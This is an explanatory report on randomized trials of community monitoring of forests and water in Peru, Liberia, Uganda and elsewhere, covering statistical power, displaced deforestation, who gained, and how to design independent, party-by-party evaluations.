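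The organisers drew lots in public, in front of all the federation leaders, to choose which 39 communities would get the programme and which 37 would carry on as before. Three of the 39 never took part. One was heavily involved in the timber trade and wasn't interested, and staff couldn't safely reach the other two because of illegal activity nearby. The researchers still counted all three in the monitoring group, since dropping them would have removed hard cases from only one side of the comparison.

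Software compared satellite images and flagged patches of 30 by 30 metres that had lost tree cover. Most villages lacked reliable internet, so couriers took the alerts upriver on USB drives once a month, according to Rainforest Foundation US's *Indigenous communities in the Peruvian Amazon equipped with remote sensing technology* (2021). Each community had selected three monitors, though not necessarily by a vote. The monitors were paid for patrolling once a month, however many reports they filed. They loaded the alerts onto phones, walked to the flagged patches and recorded what they found. The community's assembly then decided whether to confront the intruders, call the authorities or do nothing.

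| Period | Estimated change in forest loss per community | 95% interval | Publicised fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year one | 8.4 ha less | 19.4 ha less to 2.6 ha more | 52% |
| Year two | 3.3 ha less | 13.6 ha less to 7.0 ha more | 21% |

Each percentage is the estimate divided by the loss in the comparison communities, about 16 hectares a year. Rainforest Foundation US publicised the percentages without their intervals, and the year-two interval runs from a fall of almost 90% to a rise of about 45%. The nonprofit also said the programme had saved 456 hectares, at a cost of about $5 per ton of carbon dioxide. That area is the sum of the two yearly estimates multiplied by 39, so if the true effect was half as large, each ton cost twice as much.

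The best estimate is still a sizeable reduction in forest loss, so it would be just as wrong to conclude that the programme failed. Chance alone would produce a first-year result this favourable only about 6% of the time. The reduction was concentrated in the half of the communities where earlier losses had been highest, since the others had little forest loss to prevent. In the high-loss communities, the estimated first-year reduction was 22.0 hectares, with an interval from a 46.3-hectare reduction to a 2.3-hectare increase.

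A state campaign against coca growing may explain the smaller effect in year two. It seems to have reduced clearing in some of the worst-hit comparison communities, which would narrow the gap between the groups even if the monitors did just as well as before. Slough and colleagues found no sign that clearing had moved to nearby land, although those estimates were imprecise too.

The trial tested alerts, training and pay together, so nobody knows how much the technology contributed. Alerts alone might have done little. Slough and colleagues cite earlier research that found no evidence that alert systems by themselves had reduced deforestation, either globally or in Latin America. A trial could isolate the technology's effect by training and paying monitors in every community but sending alerts to only half of the communities.

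### How many communities a clear answer needs

The standard error measures how far chance typically pushes an estimate from the truth. A 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors on each side, so the first-year interval implies a standard error of

(19.4 + 2.6) / (2 × 1.96) ≈ 5.6 hectares.

Researchers usually want at least an 80% chance of detecting an effect if it is real, which they call 80% power. With the usual two-sided test, the standard error must then be no larger than the effect divided by 2.8 (1.96 for the test plus 0.84 for the power). For an effect of 8.4 hectares, that is 3.0 hectares. Standard errors shrink with the square root of the number of communities, so the trial would have needed

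76 × (5.6 / 3.0)² ≈ 266 communities,

or 3.5 times as many as it had. With 76, it had only about a one-in-three chance of detecting a true effect of 8.4 hectares. Slough and colleagues had planned a one-sided test, which asks only whether forest loss fell. That lowers the requirement to about 210, but still exceeds the 122 communities that were eligible.

The monitors filed 8,107 reports, but more data from each community wouldn't have improved precision much. Precision depends on how much forest loss varies between communities. A few large clearings account for much of the total, and several of them could end up in the same group by chance.

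If the alerts account for half of the 8.4 hectares, testing them alone would take four times as many communities, or roughly 1,060. A trial limited to threatened communities could be smaller, because detecting an effect of 22.0 hectares would take only about 95 of them. But estimates for subgroups often shrink in repeat trials, so 95 may be too few.

### Monitors as new authorities

The programme's effects on local power were clearer than its effects on forest. Slough and colleagues surveyed 742 households in 63 of the communities and asked who was responsible for the forest. The programme raised the share who named the monitors by 22.5 percentage points, with an interval from 14.4 to 30.6. Fewer people named traditional leaders or said they didn't know. In communities with the programme, 91% of residents could name at least one monitor.

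Residents also became less willing to act together to protect the forest. They offered less compensation to members of community patrols, and fewer relied on assemblies or shared patrols to learn what was happening in the forest. Overall participation in community assemblies did not fall.

Slough and colleagues interpret this as patrolling becoming a paid job. When everyone is supposed to patrol, some people leave it to their neighbours, and paying three monitors solves that problem. But if the money stops, the village could lose its paid patrols after its volunteers have got out of the habit. The programme ran throughout the two years the researchers measured, so the trial can't show whether this happens. The monitors' new authority also makes it more important that residents can replace them.

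### Six countries, 747 communities

The Peruvian trial was one of six that researchers coordinated so they could combine the results. *Adoption of community monitoring improves common pool resource management across contexts*, by Slough, Rubenson and colleagues, compares 400 communities assigned to monitoring with 347 others. The trials covered forests in Peru, Liberia and Uganda, groundwater in Brazil and Costa Rica, and polluted surface water in Chinese cities. In each country, the organisers trained and paid local people to monitor the resource for about a year and report to residents. Many monitors did this without AI, so the study is mainly evidence about community monitoring in general.

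Across all six countries, monitoring reduced use of the resources and increased users' knowledge and satisfaction "by modest amounts". The fall in use is unlikely to be due to chance (p < 0.005), but the average effect was smaller than the one in Peru. The combined study therefore strengthens the evidence that community monitoring has an effect, but makes it less likely that a village elsewhere would see a fall close to 52%.

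Some communities barely used what they received. Purohit, in a brief with the same title, reports that far fewer communities monitored in Brazil than in the other five countries, where at least 80% monitored in every quarter. Activity in Brazil also declined over the year. The organisations running the Brazilian programme had less presence on the ground, and the water-level instruments didn't work in every community. *Understanding uptake of community groundwater monitoring in rural Brazil* found that communities were less likely to take up monitoring if their leaders or residents had difficulty coordinating.

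A trial in Costa Rica assigned monitoring by lot to 80 of 161 communities, all of which had already expressed interest. WUR, a Dutch university, reports modest, imprecisely estimated improvements in water use, water quality and satisfaction. The programme appeared at least as cost-effective at saving groundwater as one that encouraged households in the same region to install water-efficient equipment.

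Monitoring had no consistent effect on stewardship, meaning people's disapproval of harmful uses and their willingness to help protect the resource. Stewardship rose in Liberia, perhaps because the programme gave residents some say in managing their forests, where they had previously had little. It fell in Peru, perhaps because monitors took over work that residents had shared.

### Where the cutting went in Uganda

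Monitoring can protect one area of forest by driving people to use another. *Can community monitoring save the commons?* (Eisenbarth, Graham and Rigterink, 2021) studied 110 Ugandan villages with legal rights to manage a shared forest. In each of 60 villages, six paid residents walked forest paths each month, recorded cut trees, grazing animals and charcoal-making, and presented the results on a poster at a village meeting.

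Overall forest use didn't fall. In the areas the monitors walked, 0.2% of the land lost its trees, compared with 0.4% in the comparison villages. This saved about 450 square metres of forest per village. But less closely monitored forest nearby and forest beside neighbouring villages lost an extra 12,600 square metres per village, 28 times the area saved. An evaluator who looked only along the monitored paths would have reported that the programme halved deforestation and missed the increase elsewhere.

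The size of this shift is uncertain. The neighbours of two villages lost an unusually large amount of forest, and leaving them out makes the overall increase much smaller. Counting the private land around people's homes brings the overall effect close to zero. The estimate of 450 square metres saved is also uncertain, because the result weakens when the researchers allow for neighbouring patches being similar.

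Eisenbarth and colleagues tentatively attribute part of the shift to fear of punishment. Villagers who attended meetings about the forest thought neighbours were more likely to notice rule-breaking and penalties were more likely to follow. But people chose whether to attend, so the meetings may not have caused those beliefs. The villages' official rules didn't change, and there was little sign that residents had come to disapprove more of breaking them. People from neighbouring villages may also have cut more.

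Peru may have avoided this because outsiders did most of the clearing and usually reached the forest by river, and much of the accessible riverbank was inside Indigenous territory. A Ugandan family that needs firewood can walk to the next stand of trees. Fixed cameras also give people a reason to go elsewhere, and the women at Corbett went deeper into the forest to avoid them. Eisenbarth and colleagues suggest monitoring more of the forest or making the monitored places harder to predict. Monitoring more of the forest would also record more residents, so a village may prefer to provide another source of firewood.

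### Who gained in Liberia

The Liberian trial shows how one programme can succeed for some parties and fail for others. *Citizen monitoring promotes informed and inclusive forest governance in Liberia* (Christensen, Hartman and Samii, 2021) studied 120 communities, half of which received monitoring. Chiefs nominated the monitors, who patrolled the forest about three times in a year and reported to public meetings. The table shows the changes in each group's survey answers in standard deviations, with standard errors in brackets. An estimate usually needs to be about twice its standard error before chance is an unlikely explanation.

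| Outcome | Households | Other leaders | Chiefs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Knowledge of the forest | +0.39 (0.19) | −0.20 (0.18) | +0.08 (0.16) |
| Inclusion in decisions | +0.22 (0.08) | +0.20 (0.08) | +0.06 (0.19) |
| Accountability of the chief | +0.24 (0.10) | +0.17 (0.09) | +0.41 (0.23) |
| Benefits from outside investors | +0.30 (0.15) | +0.26 (0.15) | −0.10 (0.29) |
| Conservation | −0.08 (0.08) | 0.00 (0.12) | −0.10 (0.13) |

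Households learned more, had more say and reported receiving more of the money from loggers and other outside businesses. Satellite images showed no clear change in deforestation, which makes sense because nearly all residents valued conservation, but around 30% also wanted more small-scale logging, farms and commercial concessions in the forest. A funder that paid for the programme to reduce carbon emissions could reasonably call it a failure, while a household that received its first payment from a logging crew might want the programme renewed.

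Christensen and colleagues counted the monitors among the "other leaders", and the monitors' own involvement accounts for that group's greater inclusion in decisions. Only 16% of the monitors were women, and 64% came from households with a current or former community leader. Reporting one average for "the community" would have hidden most of this.

### Evidence from 2025 and 2026

Recent work covers more places but provides less evidence of cause and effect. 3ie's *Designing effective land management programmes for both people and the environment* (2025) reviews 60 programmes in low- and middle-income countries, using studies published up to 2023. Programmes that gave local people more responsibility for managing and monitoring land tended to increase incomes and investment in conservation. The review found no clear effects on most longer-term outcomes for people or nature, and most of its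 combined estimates drew on fewer than ten programmes. Only four programmes had reliable cost data. These findings concern land management in general, not AI.

The reviewers left out another 378 studies because each measured effects on either the environment or people, but not both. Funders therefore have plenty of evidence about forests or incomes, but far less about whether one improved at the expense of the other.

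Even measuring both can miss whether people agreed to the arrangement. 3ie praises a Northern Rangelands Trust programme for reducing bare ground and improving livestock health, but the Trust also helped set up the Isiolo conservancies that lost in court.

*Community-Based Monitoring (CBM) in Practice* (Argyriou, Brofeldt and Theilade, 2026) describes projects that the Danish organisation Danmission supports in five countries. In Lebanon, residents report violations through an app and a hotline, a local nonprofit checks the reports, and some have led to enforcement. In Cambodia, communities collected credible evidence of forest crime, but political restrictions have limited its influence and exposed activists to danger. These are case studies of programmes that Danmission backs, so they are more useful for understanding how monitoring can succeed or fail than for estimating how often it does.

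Forests of the World's *Guardians of the Forest* (2026) reports that satellite tools helped community patrols in western Uganda respond to threats faster. That is encouraging, but the organisation was involved in the project. The earlier Ugandan trial also suggests checking forest that the patrols don't visit.

### An evaluation that reports by party

An evaluation has to begin before the monitoring does, because nobody can reliably reconstruct later how often rangers used to stop people or elephants used to eat the maize. The design proposed below reports each party's results separately, so that a gain for one can't cancel out a loss for another.

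| Party | What to report | What can mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Community | Forest and wildlife inside and outside the monitored area; crop losses; time and income; votes on renewal | Number of alerts |
| Monitored people | Stops, searches and arrests, including those that led nowhere; complaints made and upheld; grazing or gathering given up | Number of convictions |
| Users | Hours, pay, injuries and threats; share of alerts that justified a trip | Distance patrolled |
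| Funder | Cost per result, with its uncertainty | A percentage without an interval |
| State | Cases that held up in court; data requests granted, narrowed and refused | Number of arrests |
| Developer | Missed events and false alerts at this site | Accuracy measured elsewhere |

Alert and report counts, like snare counts, are poor measures of success. In Peru, the monitors walked no further over the first year, but their monthly reports doubled, probably because they had learned where to look.

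Arrest figures should be reported with the number of stops. Suppose rangers stop 60 people and arrest 12 in the year before a system starts, then stop 90 and arrest 15 in the year after. An agency could report 25% more arrests, but the number of people rangers stopped and let go would have risen from 48 to 75. Someone other than the rangers should count the stops. Complaints are a weaker guide, since they may rise only because a new phone line makes complaining easier.

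Average income can hide losses too. If three paid monitors each gain $600 a year and the other 97 households each lose $10 worth of firewood or grazing, the average household gains $8.30 while 97% of households are worse off. The evaluator should therefore report time and income separately for monitors, farmers, herders and people who gather firewood.

The number of data requests a village refused means little without the number it received. A village that refused none may have received none, or its monitors may have sent every photo an officer asked for. The evaluator should compare the written requests with the access logs and report any searches that nobody had formally requested.

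The last measure is whether people would choose the system again. There is little evidence on this. In 2021, Danielsen and colleagues knew of only three studies of how local people perceive monitoring and what makes them take it up. The evaluator should hold a secret vote, with options such as keeping the satellite alerts but removing the cameras from footpaths, and should count each group separately. If only 4 of 40 firewood collectors vote to renew, but 136 of 160 other adults do, the overall result is 70% in favour even though the people who meet the cameras most often have overwhelmingly rejected the system. Very small groups should be combined, because separate counts could reveal how individuals voted.

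A federation with 20 villages and enough money for ten could draw lots to decide which get the system first. The others would serve as a comparison for a year and then get the system if they still wanted it. Twenty villages would be too few to measure the effect on forest loss precisely. If losses varied as much as they did in Peru, the standard error would be about 11 hectares, so the evaluation could reliably detect only a reduction of about 31 hectares per village, nearly twice what Peru's comparison communities lost in a year. It could be more informative about frequent events, such as whether farmers received elephant warnings in time or how often rangers stopped herders. A single village can record the same things before and after it gets the system, but should treat any changes as clues, since a drought or a new road could also explain them.

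Outsiders should measure any forest damage that communities push onto other people's land. *Moving from Measuring, Reporting, Verification (MRV) of Forest Carbon to Community Mapping*, which draws on pilot projects in Mexico, warns that communities may willingly report damage that others push onto their land but are less willing to report damage they push onto someone else's. Satellite images of the surrounding forest can show the clearing without recording who did it.

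### Who should hold the results

Nearly everyone involved has a reason to prefer favourable results. Paul Ferraro, an editor of the journal issue that published the six-country trials, told Newswise that professional rewards for impressive results make research less accurate. The organisers therefore had the teams study the same question with the same methods, and limited what they could change after seeing the data. A funder hoping to expand a programme, or a developer hoping to sell it, has at least as strong an incentive to choose the most favourable figure.

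The parties should therefore agree on the measures, the comparison and the publication date before the system starts, and pay an independent evaluator in advance. The community should keep the raw records. The evaluator should hold a copy of the anonymised results and publish them on the agreed date, whatever they show. Slough and colleagues did much of this in Peru, where they registered their plan beforehand and made anonymised data public.

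The community should see the results first and have perhaps 30 days to correct errors, remove sensitive locations and add a reply. No party, including the village council, should be able to block publication, because a headman could otherwise suppress complaints about his own monitors. This rule limits the community's authority over its data, which the CARE principles protect, so the evaluator needs the community's agreement at the start. The community could still refuse any later evaluation.

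Published results may need to be less specific where details could put people in danger. Where the authorities retaliate against activists, the evaluator could combine results from several villages. If only two women complained about a ranger, even the number might identify them, so the public version could say "fewer than five" while the arbiter receives the full account. The evaluator should present the results, including the intervals, at a village meeting in the local language before the funder issues a press release.
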